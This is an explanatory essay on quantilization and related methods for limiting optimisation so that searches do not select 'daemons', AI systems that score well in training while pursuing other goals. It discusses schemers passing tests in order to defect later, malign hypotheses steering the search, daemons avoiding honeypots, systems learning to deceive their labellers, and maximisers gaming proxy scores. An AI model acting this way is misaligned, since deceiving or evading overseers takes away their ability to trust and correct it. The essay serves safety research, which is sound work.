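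Good policies are hard to find. The AI has to judge each candidate over the entire task, probably in a simulation, since trying bad policies on a real factory would defeat the purpose. At q = 0.1 it needs only about ten candidates to find one it can use, but the result is no better than a good human attempt. Quantilizing twenty steps separately at q = 0.1 takes about 200 sampled actions. To select equally hard among whole policies, the AI would have to simulate about 10²⁰ of them. Quantilizing each step gets a great deal of optimisation from a few samples, but the guarantee was meant to limit that optimisation. Designers might train a network to find good policies with less computation, but the training could produce a mesa-optimiser.

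### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy's *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (2018) shows how to avoid sampling when the world is small enough to describe completely. Her setting is a finite Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step decisions, with a finite list of states, a finite list of actions, and known probabilities for which state follows each action. Every state has a reward, which acts as the proxy score. Each step has λ times the weight of the one before, with λ below 1.

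A reference policy σ, such as the habits of a human operator, replaces the base distribution. Let Zσ(s) be the share of time that the reference policy spends in state s, with later steps given less weight, and let Zπ(s) be the share for some other policy π. Kosoy assumes that each state may also carry an unknown, non-negative penalty, and that the reference policy's average penalty is at most 1. The designers choose a weight η for the penalty and look for the policy that maximises the worst-case value of reward minus η times penalty. Kosoy calls this policy quantilal.

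As in Taylor's proof for a single decision, an adversary does the most damage by concentrating the whole penalty in one place. Here that is the state which π visits most often relative to σ. The worst-case value of π is therefore

(average reward of π) − η · (largest value of Zπ(s)/Zσ(s) over all states s).

The penalty is applied once, for the state the policy overuses most relative to the reference policy, however many steps the task has. The policy cannot visit a state that the reference policy never visits, because the ratio of their visit frequencies would be infinite.

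In one example, a factory under the reference policy is idle 89.9 per cent of the time, productive 10 per cent and under a daemon's control 0.1 per cent. The rewards for these states are 0, 1 and 2 respectively, and η is 0.05. If the AI can divide its time among the states freely, its best policy is to make the two rewarding states 9.9 times as common. The factory is then productive 99 per cent of the time and under the daemon's control 1 per cent, which guarantees a value of about 0.51. A maximiser would leave the daemon in control permanently to get a reward of 2. Permanent control is a thousand times the reference share, so the maximiser's worst case is 2 − (0.05 × 1,000) = −48.

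If the AI could jump between states at will, the quantilal policy would be an ordinary quantilizer with q at about 0.1. In a real process it can't, so no simple rule about a top fraction describes the policy.

Kosoy finds the policy by solving a linear program, which standard methods can do quickly. The unknowns are the shares of time that the AI spends in each state taking each action. They must add up to 1, and the time spent in each state must match the time that flows into it from the start and from other states. The shares must also be zero for any state that the reference policy never reaches. The solution is the set of shares with the highest guaranteed value. In each state, the AI then takes each action with probability equal to that action's share of the time spent there. The computation time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, as it does for ordinary optimisation.

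Kosoy also proved that the policy can choose actions based on the current state alone, although it usually has to randomise. Its guaranteed value is never below the reference policy's.

Kosoy suspects that calculating a policy from a fixed model of the world, as a method like this does, cannot create mesa-optimisers, because the calculation involves no learning. Any mesa-optimiser would then have to come from the model. But the policy can still build a daemon in the world, and two problems limit the protection against that.

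In the factory, the states must include which software changes the AI has already made, because the changes are dangerous only in combination. Twenty yes-or-no changes give about a million states, and 50 give about 10¹⁵, which is far too many to list.

A daemon that nobody can remove is also a trap, a state that the process never leaves. Suppose the reference policy has a one-in-a-million chance of creating one at each step, and λ is 0.9999, so the task effectively lasts about 10,000 steps. The reference policy then spends about 1 per cent of its weighted time under the daemon's control. A policy allowed to visit states up to 100 times as often could spend nearly all its weighted time there. The factor of 100 applies only once, but the probability it multiplies grows with the length of the task.

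Carey mentions a 2017 analysis by Everitt and colleagues of quantilization in ergodic problems, where an agent can always recover from a mistake. That assumption rules out permanent daemons. Kosoy hoped to extend quantilal control to worlds with traps, if the designers know that the reference policy rarely falls into them, and to reinforcement learning, where the system must learn how the world works by trial and error.

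### Lowering q until the task succeeds

Someone still has to decide how hard the system should select. Kosoy has proposed a scheme that adjusts q automatically, called autocalibrating quantilized reinforcement learning. She has in mind projects in which people carry out a decisive act themselves, using AI-designed tools such as molecular machines. The system attempts the task in separate episodes and receives a reward that its designers defined formally. The reward is only a proxy, since it includes no penalty for killing people along the way.

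The scheme depends on what Kosoy calls the relative difficulty assumption, which is that doing the task as intended is easier than any attack, such as gaming the score or causing a catastrophic side effect. "Easier" means that the system needs less optimisation to find the intended solution than to find an attack. If the assumption is true, some value of q is small enough for the system to find the intended solution but too large to favour an attack.

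The designers don't have to know that value. They set a goal for expected total reward, and the system gradually reduces q until it meets the goal. Suppose one policy in 1,000 reaches the goal as intended and one in a billion reaches it by an attack. A system that has to succeed almost every time stops at a q of about 0.001, where the probability of an attack is at most one in a million. If the designers had guessed a q of one in a billion, the system might have chosen only attacks.

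This gives good protection only if intended success is much easier than a successful attack. Let G be the base probability of an intended success and A the base probability of a successful attack. When the system stops at q = G + A, it keeps every successful policy and nothing else, so it chooses an attack with probability A/(G + A). If attacks are half as common as intended solutions, it chooses an attack one time in three. For that probability to be about one in 1,000, attacks must be about 1,000 times rarer than intended solutions.

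The system also doesn't know how its environment works, so it considers several hypotheses at once. One of them may be malign, having predicted well so far in order to influence what the system does later. Such a hypothesis could try to make the system reduce q well below what the task needs, until attacks become likely.

Careless averaging would make this easy. Suppose the goal is an expected reward of 0.9. The system gives 70 per cent of its confidence to an honest hypothesis, which predicts a reward of 1 at q = 0.01, and 30 per cent to a malign hypothesis, which predicts a reward of 0 until q falls to one in a million. The average expected reward at q = 0.01 is only 0.7, so the system would keep reducing q to one in a million. The malign hypothesis has then made it select 10,000 times harder than necessary, even though the system always considered the honest hypothesis more likely.

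Kosoy therefore treats two sources of uncertainty differently. The performance goal averages only over chance events within one hypothesis, while the safety limit on the expected cost of overshooting also averages over the hypotheses. In the example, a q of one in a million is a huge overshoot if the honest hypothesis is true, and that hypothesis has 70 per cent of the weight, so the expected cost is too high. The system can safely try q = 0.01 first. If the task succeeds, the malign hypothesis's prediction was false and it loses credibility. If the task fails, the system has wasted some episodes but learned that it needs a smaller q. Caution requires extra trials, and Kosoy wants the algorithm to balance safety against the number of trials.

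This defence works only while the system gives an honest hypothesis a reasonable share of its confidence. If it gives the malign one 99.9999 per cent, it expects very little harm from an overshoot and goes ahead. In a discussion of a related proposal, a reader objected that a daemon could arise in the procedure that updates the hypotheses, particularly if that procedure relies on complicated shortcuts. Kosoy replied that she would use only an algorithm that provably, or at least conjecturally, converges on the correct hypothesis. This answers the objection if someone finds such an algorithm and has the computing power to run it. Kosoy also discussed non-Cartesian daemons, which would act through the physical side effects of being computed, for instance by corrupting the computer. She assumes that the system's core computer is too weak to produce such an attack by itself, so the danger comes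 from computations that the system runs on an external computer. She hopes to give the system informed starting beliefs about these side effects, such as that the vast majority of programs won't hack the computer. The system should then be willing to run computations without being overconfident about their safety, and better computer security would make this balance easier to achieve.

### Who could check the relative difficulty assumption?

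Attacks, like delegation to a maximiser, become easier relative to the task as the task gets harder. A break-in that lets the system overwrite its own reward works equally well whether the task is to design a bolt or a molecular machine. Poor computer security makes such break-ins more common. A good model of the system's supervisors also makes attacks more common, because the system can use it to find ways to deceive them.

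Designers can help the assumption hold through conventional security work, which makes the intended solution easier to find than an attack. Kosoy accepts that nobody can manually secure a system against superintelligent attacks, but the security only has to withstand attacks that the system can find at the weakest selection that completes the task.

Keeping human models out of the system is harder when the reward uses concepts that the system has to learn from examples. The system may learn "people would label this a safe design" instead of "this is a safe design", which creates an incentive to deceive the labellers. Kosoy suggests giving the system a second set of data, about people, and accepting only models of the task that don't help to compress it, since these presumably contain no hidden model of people. But the system has to study the data about people to make this comparison, and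 Kosoy calls it "a big 'if'" whether designers can secure that intermediate computation against non-Cartesian daemons.

It is easier to measure how common successful policies are than how common attacks are. The system learns how common successful policies are as it reduces q, although a recorded success may be an attack that nobody noticed. Security testers can refute the assumption by finding an easy attack. If they find none, attacks may be rare, or the testers may have looked in the wrong places. Direct sampling could not confirm that the probability of an attack is very small, just as it could not for delegation among human actions.

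Kosoy proposes planting honeypots, which are harmless goals that earn the maximum reward and that the designers can detect. A honeypot should be harder to reach than the intended solution but easier than a real attack. For example, if the AI is not supposed to have internet access, it might earn the maximum reward for sending a particular harmless message to a set address. If the AI gets online before it can do the task properly, it sends the message, collects the reward and acts randomly for the rest of the episode, because it has no more reward to gain. The designers then learn that their assumption about internet access was false and can stop.

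A honeypot should catch a policy that breaks out in order to score well. It is less likely to catch a daemon, which may score well only to further its own aims and has a reason not to send the message if it realises what the message is for. The designers also have to guess which routes an attack would take, and they lacked much the same knowledge at the beginning.

### Carey's experiments

Carey's 2019 experiments were an early test of quantilization on tasks with many steps. They used three simulated games, each with recordings of human play, a proxy score and a measure of true performance that the learners did not receive.

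| Game | Human recordings | Proxy score | True performance | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Loses a point for every step | SARSA |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Length of the episode plus distance moved | PPO |
| Video Pinball | 380 | In-game score | In-game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Rainbow |

Carey trained three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, SARSA, PPO and Rainbow, to maximise the proxy. For the other baseline, he trained a network to imitate all the recordings. For the quantilizers, he ranked complete episodes by proxy score and trained networks to imitate only the best fraction. This corresponds to quantilizing over whole policies, which avoids the multiplication over steps.

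The maximisers gamed the proxy. In Mountain Car, where a car must climb out of a valley to a finish line on the right, SARSA kept the car on the right-hand hill and never finished. PPO made the Hopper lean so far forward that it fell over. Rainbow trapped the pinball between the bumpers.

Carey tried q at 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, using five random seeds for each setting. The quantilizers beat the maximisers in every game, but only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than imitation. Carey nevertheless writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". The theory does not predict this pattern. Only Video Pinball meets the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, because its hidden effect is only ever a penalty, and reducing q produced no clear trend there.

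Small samples may be part of the reason, since the best 1 per cent of 380 pinball games is only about four games for a network to learn from. The Hopper networks also departed from the theory, because they predicted what a player would do with each joint and then took the average action. If half the players push a joint forwards and half push it back, the average is to leave it still, which no player does. The 1/q bound doesn't hold at all for an agent that can take actions with zero probability in the base distribution.

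Carey measured gaming of the proxy score and did not look for daemons. The quantilizers for Mountain Car and Hopper were also unlikely to contain one, because each was a network with two layers of 20 nodes, far smaller than the restricted networks that Yudkowsky thought could probably never contain a daemon.

Scaling the method up would require a reliable way to train a system that selects exactly as hard as q specifies. One contributor to a reader discussion about risk-averse AI, on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, says that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

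## Choosing a program by random sampling

A designer can obtain a program without training by drawing programs at random and keeping one that passes a test. Suppose the factory needs software to forecast its energy use. The designer generates random programs, runs each on last year's records, and installs the first that forecasts accurately enough. This closely resembles Christiano's case, in which a search for an accurate predictor finds a reasoner that predicts well only because good predictors survive.

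The procedure is a quantilizer that scores each program 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, with q set to the share of the base distribution that passes. It therefore samples only programs that pass, in proportion to their base probabilities. When the programs are neural networks, researchers call the method "guess and check". *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) notes that drawing networks until one passes is equivalent to a single draw from the base distribution, conditioned on passing.

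### The chance of selecting a daemon

Let β be the share of daemons in the base distribution, and s the share of those daemons that pass the test. A single random draw produces a passing daemon with probability βs, and a passing program of any kind with probability q. The chance that the selected program is a daemon is therefore

P(daemon | selected) = βs/q.

The 1/q bound gives a ceiling of β/q, the same expression with s set to 1. The exact figure never exceeds this ceiling, but calculating that figure requires estimating how often daemons pass.

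Suppose that one random program in a billion is a daemon (β = 10⁻⁹), one program in a million passes the test (q = 10⁻⁶), and half of the daemons pass (s = 0.5). The selected program is then a daemon 0.05 per cent of the time. Suppose the designer then demands better forecasts, so that only one program in a trillion passes (q = 10⁻¹²) and only one daemon in 2,000 passes (s = 0.0005). The selected program is then a daemon half the time.

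A representative batch of 10¹⁸ programs contains a billion daemons. The easier test passes a trillion programs, 500 million of them daemons. The harder test passes a million programs, 500,000 of them daemons. The harder test eliminates 99.9 per cent of the daemons that passed the easier test, but 99.99995 per cent of the other programs that passed it.

What matters, then, is how much likelier daemons are to pass than other programs. If r is the share of other programs that pass, the odds that the selected program is a daemon are

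β/(1 − β) · s/r.

The test affects these odds only through the ratio s/r. With β still at one in a billion, the possibilities include these:

| Programs that pass (q) | Daemons that pass (s) | Daemons' advantage (s/r) | Chance of selecting a daemon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.5 | 500,000 | 0.05% |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.0005 | 1,000,000,000 | 50% |
| 10⁻¹² | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 500,000 | 0.05% |
| 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 1 | 0.0000001% |

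A stricter test does no harm if it eliminates daemons as fast as other programs. If daemons have no advantage at all, the chance of selecting one stays at β, however small q becomes.

Daemons could easily have an enormous advantage, because most random programs do nothing useful, while a program that can plan and can recognise a test can attempt almost any test. Suppose the designer sets a series of unrelated forecasting problems, and each one eliminates 99 per cent of the remaining ordinary programs but only 10 per cent of the remaining daemons. Each problem then multiplies the odds of selecting a daemon by 90. If the chance starts at one in a billion, it reaches 6 per cent after four problems and 86 per cent after five.

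This growth eventually stops. After several problems, the ordinary programs that remain are mostly competent, honest forecasters, which should solve the next problem about as often as a daemon would, so further tests leave the odds roughly unchanged. If competent honest programs are 1,000 times as common as daemons in the base distribution, and both kinds always pass, the chance of selecting a daemon never rises above about 0.1 per cent. If the ratio is reversed, it approaches 99.9 per cent. For a strict test, a tiny β is therefore not reassuring by itself, and the designer needs to know how common daemons are relative to equally capable honest programs.

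The designer also has to run the programs that fail. Finding one that passes takes an average of 1/q draws, which include an average of β/q daemons. That is a million programs and 0.001 daemons with the easier test, and a trillion programs and about 1,000 daemons with the harder one. All of these programs run on the designer's computer, where a non-Cartesian daemon, which acts through the side effects of being computed, could do damage without passing the test. The formula leaves out this risk because it covers only the program the designer installs.

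### Does a mild search help?

*How the MtG Color Wheel Explains AI Safety*, an online essay that sorts AI safety ideas by the five colours of the card game Magic: The Gathering, suggests that one way to keep a search from creating a daemon is to "just not push it too hard". This matches the Arbital condition about weak optimisation pressure. For a quantilizer, it means keeping q large. At q = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁹, the chance of selecting a daemon is at most one in ten million, even if every daemon passes.

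A reader in an online discussion of quantilizers suggested that a quantilizer is mild in its internal workings as well as its effects, and that this could avert problems with inner optimisers. The reader did not develop the idea, but random sampling has a property that supports it: each draw is independent of earlier draws. Natural selection produced brains by building on partial successes, and the step-by-step search that trains a neural network also builds on them. A random sampler can't assemble a daemon this way. It can find only daemons that the base distribution already contains, and only as often as they occur there.

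Another reader, commenting on the Magic essay, objected that a daemon could aim for the accepted range rather than the top of the ranking. A quantilizer is particularly vulnerable to this because a daemon that forecasts slightly better than the threshold is as likely to be selected as an equally common program that forecasts perfectly.

The objection refutes one reason for trusting mild search, the idea that daemons appear only among the very best candidates. Even at a mild threshold, s may be close to 1. But the ceiling of β/q already allows for s = 1, so it still holds. Mild search is therefore safe if daemons are rare in the base distribution, whether or not they try hard.

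The same reader found it odd that stricter requirements should make daemons more likely, because an optimiser that works against people's interests ought to find them harder to meet. Whether a stricter test hinders daemons depends on what it measures. A test on past records doesn't hinder a daemon, since it can forecast those honestly and wait to misbehave. A strict limit on computing time might hinder it considerably, because it needs time to plan as well as to forecast. Tightening the limit could then reduce s faster than r and make daemons less likely.

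In practice, mild search of random programs also rarely finds anything useful. If programs are random strings of bits and the shortest good forecaster is 1,000 bits long, only about one program in 10³⁰¹ begins with those bits. Nearly everything a quantilizer keeps at q = 0.01 is therefore worthless. For mild search to help, useful programs must already be common in the base distribution, and somebody has to produce that distribution without filling it with daemons.

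### Sampling rockets blindly

In Taylor's rocket model, from *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, daemons happen to have no advantage. A design works if its scrambled form begins with 100 zeros, and the first digit of the unscrambled design determines whether it is treacherous. Taylor's post does not give the result for a blind sampler, which draws random strings until one works, but that result follows from the set-up.

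Half of all random strings have the treacherous first digit, so β = 0.5. A good scrambling function gives no hint of its output from the first digit of its input, so treacherous and honest designs work equally often, about one time in 2¹⁰⁰. Then s = q = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and

P(treacherous | works) = 0.5 × 2⁻¹⁰⁰/2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 0.5.

The sampler applies 100 bits of selection, far more than in any of the examples above, but the share of treacherous designs doesn't change. This is because optimisation pressure alone does not favour treachery. In Taylor's story, the cleverer adviser favours it, so every design the adviser produces is treacherous.

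The blind sampler can do better still by checking the first digit of each design, rejecting the treacherous ones and drawing again. It then needs two working designs on average instead of one, but never ends up with a treacherous one. A real designer couldn't detect treachery by checking a digit, so would be left with the one-half chance.

Sampling is also far too slow. A computer that tested a billion designs a second would need some 40 trillion years to find one that works. The agent consults the adviser because the adviser can find one in a reasonable time. Any search that is too hard to do blindly creates the same temptation to rely on a source of good candidates. Such a source saves a great deal of work, but the designer then has to trust whatever chose the candidates.

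Taylor finds it strange that the adviser would know things that the agent simulating it does not, since the agent's own computation produced that knowledge. Logical inductors have a version of this problem. A logical inductor is an idealised reasoner that forms its beliefs through a market in which many small programs trade. Some of these programs "know" facts about computations before the inductor does, and at first the inductor can learn those facts only from their trades.

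Taylor suggests it may be possible to design a reasoner that learns every fact computed anywhere inside it, so that no part has private knowledge to exploit. The main obstacle would arise if simulating agents with different values were the most efficient way to discover certain facts about unrelated subjects, and the reasoner could not learn directly from those agents' thoughts. A reader added that extracting the knowledge might take unreasonably long. For example, an agent might need exponential time to solve a problem exactly, while the adviser approximates the answer in quadratic time with a small, unknown bias. The agent could have good evidence that the approximation works but be unable to find out how it works or remove the bias.

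### Small circuits and short programs

A designer could try to make daemons rarer by favouring programs that do little computation. Christiano's *Open question* considers the extreme version, choosing the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple logic gates that each act once. A short program can loop for a billion steps, but an equivalent circuit needs gates for every step. A preference for small circuits therefore penalises long reasoning, unlike a preference for short programs. Christiano attributes the daemons in Solomonoff induction, which favours short programs, to "too much compute".

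He hoped that the smallest circuit would be safe because a daemon wastes gates on deciding whether to do its job. The same reasoning could apply to a quantilizer, which doesn't have to pick the smallest circuit. Suppose that each extra gate halves a circuit's base probability, and a daemon needs 20 more gates than an honest circuit that solves the problem equally well. The daemon is then about a million times less probable than the honest circuit, and a test that both pass doesn't change that ratio. The designer only needs the honest circuits to have more total probability than all the daemons together, even if the smallest circuit is a daemon.

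Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself, since almost every realistic learning procedure strongly favours simplicity. Neural networks, for example, often use the same weights in many places, so a short description specifies a lot of computation. He hoped answering the question would produce concepts for harder problems.

In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger replied that small circuits can be deceptive. He first explains that simplicity is dangerous because many short programs are powerful optimisers with simple goals, provided they can use plenty of computation. For a complex enough task, the simplest solution is probably one of them. Most possible goals differ from the designer's, and an optimiser with a different goal may gain from passing the test so that it can defect later. Selecting for speed, however, seems to favour honesty, because a deceptive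 program has to spend time checking whether it is still in training.

Hubinger then tries to show that a preference for speed is not enough. His argument has four steps.

1. Take a varied set of tasks, such as classifying an image with the help of some training data. Assume that the smallest circuit with a good average result on these tasks works by searching for a policy and then running it.
2. Assume that on at least one of the tasks this search finds a deceptive policy.
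3. Combine the tasks into one large task, which begins by picking one of the originals at random. Performance on the large task equals average performance on the set, so the same circuit is still the smallest that does well enough.
4. That circuit behaves deceptively whenever the random pick is the bad task. The smallest circuit for a single task is therefore deceptive.

The problem in this argument comes from the circuit's internal search, even though the circuit itself is aimed at its assigned task. The search looks for policies that perform well, without favouring small ones. Hubinger calls this the problem of "forwarding the guarantee", because a safeguard on the outer search does not automatically apply to the inner one.

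Readers questioned how much the argument proves. One pointed out that its steps don't rely on any property of deception, so they would work equally well for any other trait of a circuit. The steps show that if the smallest circuit for some set of tasks is deceptive, then the smallest circuit for some single task is deceptive too. The converse is trivial, so the two questions are equivalent, and both remain open. Hubinger agreed that the result is general, and replied that the story about internal search is meant to make the assumptions plausible.

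Another reader doubted that the fastest solution would learn anything. The reader argued that people use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write down a direct solution, but that a direct solution would be faster if someone had it. Hubinger answered that a stored list of solutions gets longer with every new task while a learning algorithm stays the same size, so learning is the better option once there are enough tasks. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of any convex (bowl-shaped) function, where it is hard to imagine anything much faster than a general search method. The reader accepted that a list would fail there but expected a collection of good shortcuts to be faster than learning on most structured problems. They disagreed about which tasks people will want solved, and neither had examples of minimal circuits to examine, since finding one for an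 interesting task is far beyond anyone's ability.

A commenter on Christiano's question found Hubinger's argument reasonably convincing but asked whether the search for small circuits itself causes the deception. If it does not, a designer might still avoid deception by making any internal search favour small circuits as well.

Hubinger's argument means that β must include programs that later find daemons, as well as programs that are daemons when the designer draws them. A learning program that is not itself a daemon may pass the test, then search for policies and find one. If learners are common among the programs that pass, they could be the main source of daemons, and the formula would miss them if β were defined too narrowly.

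People replying to Christiano's question also raised cases where a small circuit is unsafe even though none of its reasoning is wasted. Suppose someone wants the smallest circuit that reproduces as successfully as humans do in a range of familiar environments. A circuit with the intended goal would have to work out from first principles which actions increase the number of descendants, which takes a lot of computation. A circuit that pursues food and friends directly is smaller. It would go on pursuing them in new environments where they no longer help reproduction, which makes it a daemon from the designer's point of view. Christiano accepted the point and said his argument plausibly applied only to daemons that perform well as a means to some other end. He thought daemons with goals that merely happened to work in training were more likely to arise, but much easier to deal with.

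The task itself may also require an agent. Suppose a circuit has to predict an agent whose actions include random noise. The smallest adequate circuit won't memorise the noise, so it pursues the agent's goals more efficiently than the agent does. If predicting an agent well requires a program to contain one, a sampler that keeps accurate predictors of agents will keep such programs.

### Experiments with randomly sampled networks

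Nobody has sampled random networks to look for daemons, but several groups have sampled them to study a similar question about generalisation, which means doing well on new data after fitting the training data. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data but behave differently on other data, and the experiments measure which kind of behaviour is most common among those settings.

In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2022), Chiang and colleagues drew random weights until a network reached a low enough error on its training data. The networks they found generalised about as well as networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts the weights in many small steps. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, point out that the tasks were very simple. The tasks had to be simple for random sampling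 to succeed. If each label were an independent coin toss, a random network would get 20 yes-or-no labels right about one time in a million, and 100 labels right about one time in 10³⁰. A real random network's labels are not independent coin tosses, but fitting more data still gets rapidly harder.

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2024) explains the success by how networks turn weights into behaviour. Bad solutions that fit the training data exist, but they occupy so little of the space of weights that random sampling is unlikely to find them. Most random weights produce simple functions, and simple functions that fit the data tend to generalise. The result held when the experimenters changed how they measured error, but disappeared when they replaced the ordinary network with an architecture designed to have no bias towards simple functions.

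According to Alexander and colleagues, however, Peleg and Hein identified confounding factors in Chiang's procedure and found that random sampling generalises worse than gradient descent. Widening a network (putting more units in each layer) improved generalisation under gradient descent but not under random sampling, whereas Chiang and colleagues had found that width helped random sampling. Peleg and Hein also found that adding layers made networks generalise worse under both methods, but they doubted this result because it contradicts a lot of evidence that deep networks generalise better.

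Alexander and colleagues therefore studied a simpler problem that they could analyse mathematically. The learner has to recover a hidden table of numbers from weighted sums of its entries. There are fewer of these measurements than entries, so many tables fit them. The hidden table has low rank, meaning that a few basic patterns generate all of its rows. The learner generalises if its guess also gives the right values for weighted sums that were not measured. It represents its guess as a product of several matrices, whose number and size correspond to the depth and width of a network.

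They proved two results about guess and check:

- As the width grows, generalisation gets worse, until a table that fits the measurements is no better on unmeasured combinations than one drawn at random without looking at the data. The proof covers linear networks and others with an anti-symmetric activation function, which means that reversing the sign of a unit's input only reverses the sign of its output. It allows most ordinary distributions over weights.
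- As the depth grows, generalisation improves until it is perfect. This proof covers linear networks with weights drawn from a bell curve and then rescaled.

In the experiments, gradient descent generalised well in both cases. For a quantilizer, choosing the width and depth is part of choosing the base distribution. Two distributions can both contain good solutions and support the same test, yet passing the test may be strong evidence of good behaviour elsewhere under one and no evidence under the other. A designer can't tell which situation applies from the test results alone.

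None of these methods would work for a large network, because the necessary q is too small. Scherlis and Belrose estimated how likely random initial weights are to behave like Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They counted a network as similar if its predictions differed from Pythia's by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities. Their estimate was

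1 in 10^(360,000,000),

or one in a number with 360 million zeros. That corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits of selection. A civilisation that managed to test 10⁵⁰ networks would reach only q = 10⁻⁵⁰.

The figure is probably smaller than q. Scherlis and Belrose measured only the region around one trained network, while q would include every network that passed the designer's test, however different its weights or answers. Their method also tends to underestimate the region's size, because it tests how far the weights can move in random directions before the behaviour changes too much, and nearly all random directions miss the few along which the weights can move a long way. The simplest version usually gives an answer that is too small by millions of orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose improved it by favouring the flatter directions, but they don't know how close the result is to the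 truth.

Even so, the 1/q bound is useless on its own at anything like this scale, because it would limit daemons only if they were rarer than one in 10^(360,000,000) among random networks. They could be that rare, since a network that plans and pursues goals is also a very particular arrangement of weights. But nobody could establish this by estimating β alone, and the risk again depends on the ratio of daemons to honest networks.

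Scherlis and Belrose have some evidence about a comparable ratio. They trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million parameters each. They trained one normally and the other, the "poisoned" network, to do well on the training data but badly on a separate set of images. By the end of training, the region of similar networks around the poisoned one was smaller, so a random draw was less likely to land there. This was true even when they measured similarity using only training images, on which the two networks behaved alike. Until about 30,000 steps, however, the poisoned network had the larger region.

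This is encouraging, since a daemon is also a network that does well on the test and badly elsewhere. Scherlis and Belrose hope that methods like theirs will eventually help to detect backdoors and scheming. But they compared a single good region with a single bad one, and the chance of sampling a given kind of network depends on the number of such regions as well as their size. If each bad region is 1,000 times smaller than the good one but there are a million bad regions, a random draw is 1,000 times more likely to land in a bad region than in the good one.

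Sampling experiments also bear on ordinary training if gradient descent selects networks in roughly the proportions that random sampling would. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this by training between 10,000 and a million small networks from random starting points. They stopped training each network when it classified all its training data correctly, then counted how often each pattern of answers on the test data appeared. They concluded that these frequencies are close to those random sampling would produce. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the claim is probably false for real networks, though they endorse weaker versions.

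### Counting schemers

Whether daemons outnumber honest programs is part of a wider dispute about scheming, which is when an AI behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a counting argument. A model needs a fairly specific goal to perform well without scheming, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because performing well in training helps it to pursue that goal afterwards. More schemers than honest models would therefore score highly, so training that selects only for high scores should probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith gives the argument some weight but also lists considerations against it. One is that a schemer has to work out when to undermine people and how to avoid getting caught, using computation that an honest model can use for its task.

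Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, with a parallel argument about overfitting, which is memorising the training data without learning anything that applies elsewhere. Vastly more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. With 1,000 new yes-or-no questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and only one is entirely right. The same counting would predict that trained networks do no better than chance on new data, but they do much better. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities without knowing how likely each one is gives no reason to expect schemers.

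Hubinger objected that their parallel counts functions, when it should count settings of the weights, or programs weighted by their simplicity. Simple functions correspond to far more settings than complicated ones do, so a count of settings predicts good generalisation, as the results of Chiang and of Teney suggest. With this correction the counting method is still usable, but its conclusion about schemers now depends on how simple schemers are.

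Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of high-scoring schemer for every kind of high-scoring honest program, and each extra bit in a program's description halves its base probability. If all of these programs pass the test, the chance of sampling a schemer depends on how much longer a schemer's description is than an honest program's. We can calculate that chance easily from the sampler's formula.

| Extra length of a schemer | Schemers per honest program | Chance of selecting a schemer |
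|---|---|---|
| 5 bits shorter | 32,000 | 99.997% |
| 5 bits longer | 31 | 97% |
| 10 bits longer | 0.98 | 49% |
| 20 bits longer | 0.001 | 0.1% |

Hubinger expects deceptive models to have shorter descriptions than genuinely aligned ones but to run more slowly, according to *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of his reasoning on the Effective Altruism Forum. Penalising slow models would favour honest ones, but he thinks it would also leave the resulting models too weak to compete. The summary describes these claims as somewhat speculative. Belrose and Pope see no reason to accept that a network contains a separate goal, however long its description, that training could swap for another while leaving everything else unchanged.

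The sampling experiments can't settle the matter, because they measure accuracy on new data that resembles the training data, and a competent schemer would be accurate on that data too.

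## Training a network by gradient descent

Random sampling can't find a large network, so the factory's designer would probably train the forecasting program by gradient descent instead. Training starts from random weights and measures the network's errors on past records. It then calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the errors fastest, makes that change and repeats. A quantilizer draws each candidate independently, whereas each candidate in gradient descent is a slightly altered copy of the previous one, so any structure that has already formed influences what forms next.

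Suppose a daemon needs ten components, and a random draw supplies each of them one time in 100. A sampler that draws all ten at once gets the full set one time in 10²⁰. A search that keeps each component as soon as it appears needs about 100 tries per component, or about 1,000 in all. A quantilizer that examined about 1,000 candidates per choice, with q = 0.001, could make the daemon at most 1,000 times likelier than it is in the base distribution, while the step-by-step search makes it almost certain.

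The calculation assumes that every component improves the score as soon as it appears. If the first nine do nothing until the tenth appears, gradient descent doesn't select for them and may never build the daemon. Step-by-step search therefore doesn't always favour daemons, but the 1/q bound doesn't limit how much it can favour them.

If Mingard and colleagues are right that training finds each function about as often as random sampling would, training behaves roughly like a quantilizer. The equivalent q would still be uselessly small for a large network. Their evidence also comes from at most a million training runs per experiment, too few to test whether training produces a one-in-a-billion kind of network as often as sampling would.

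### Bumps that steer a search

John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* informally describes how step-by-step search might create daemons. Wentworth pictures gradient descent as a ball rolling down a hilly surface with many dimensions. The ball responds only to the slope beneath it, so a small bump can hide a steep drop on the other side. Sometimes two bumps push the ball in different directions, and it follows one of them. Over a long journey, the ball tends to end up beside bumps that are good at controlling its path, because they are tall or keep it away from competing bumps. Eventually it rolls very slowly along a narrow channel with high walls, although much lower ground exists elsewhere.

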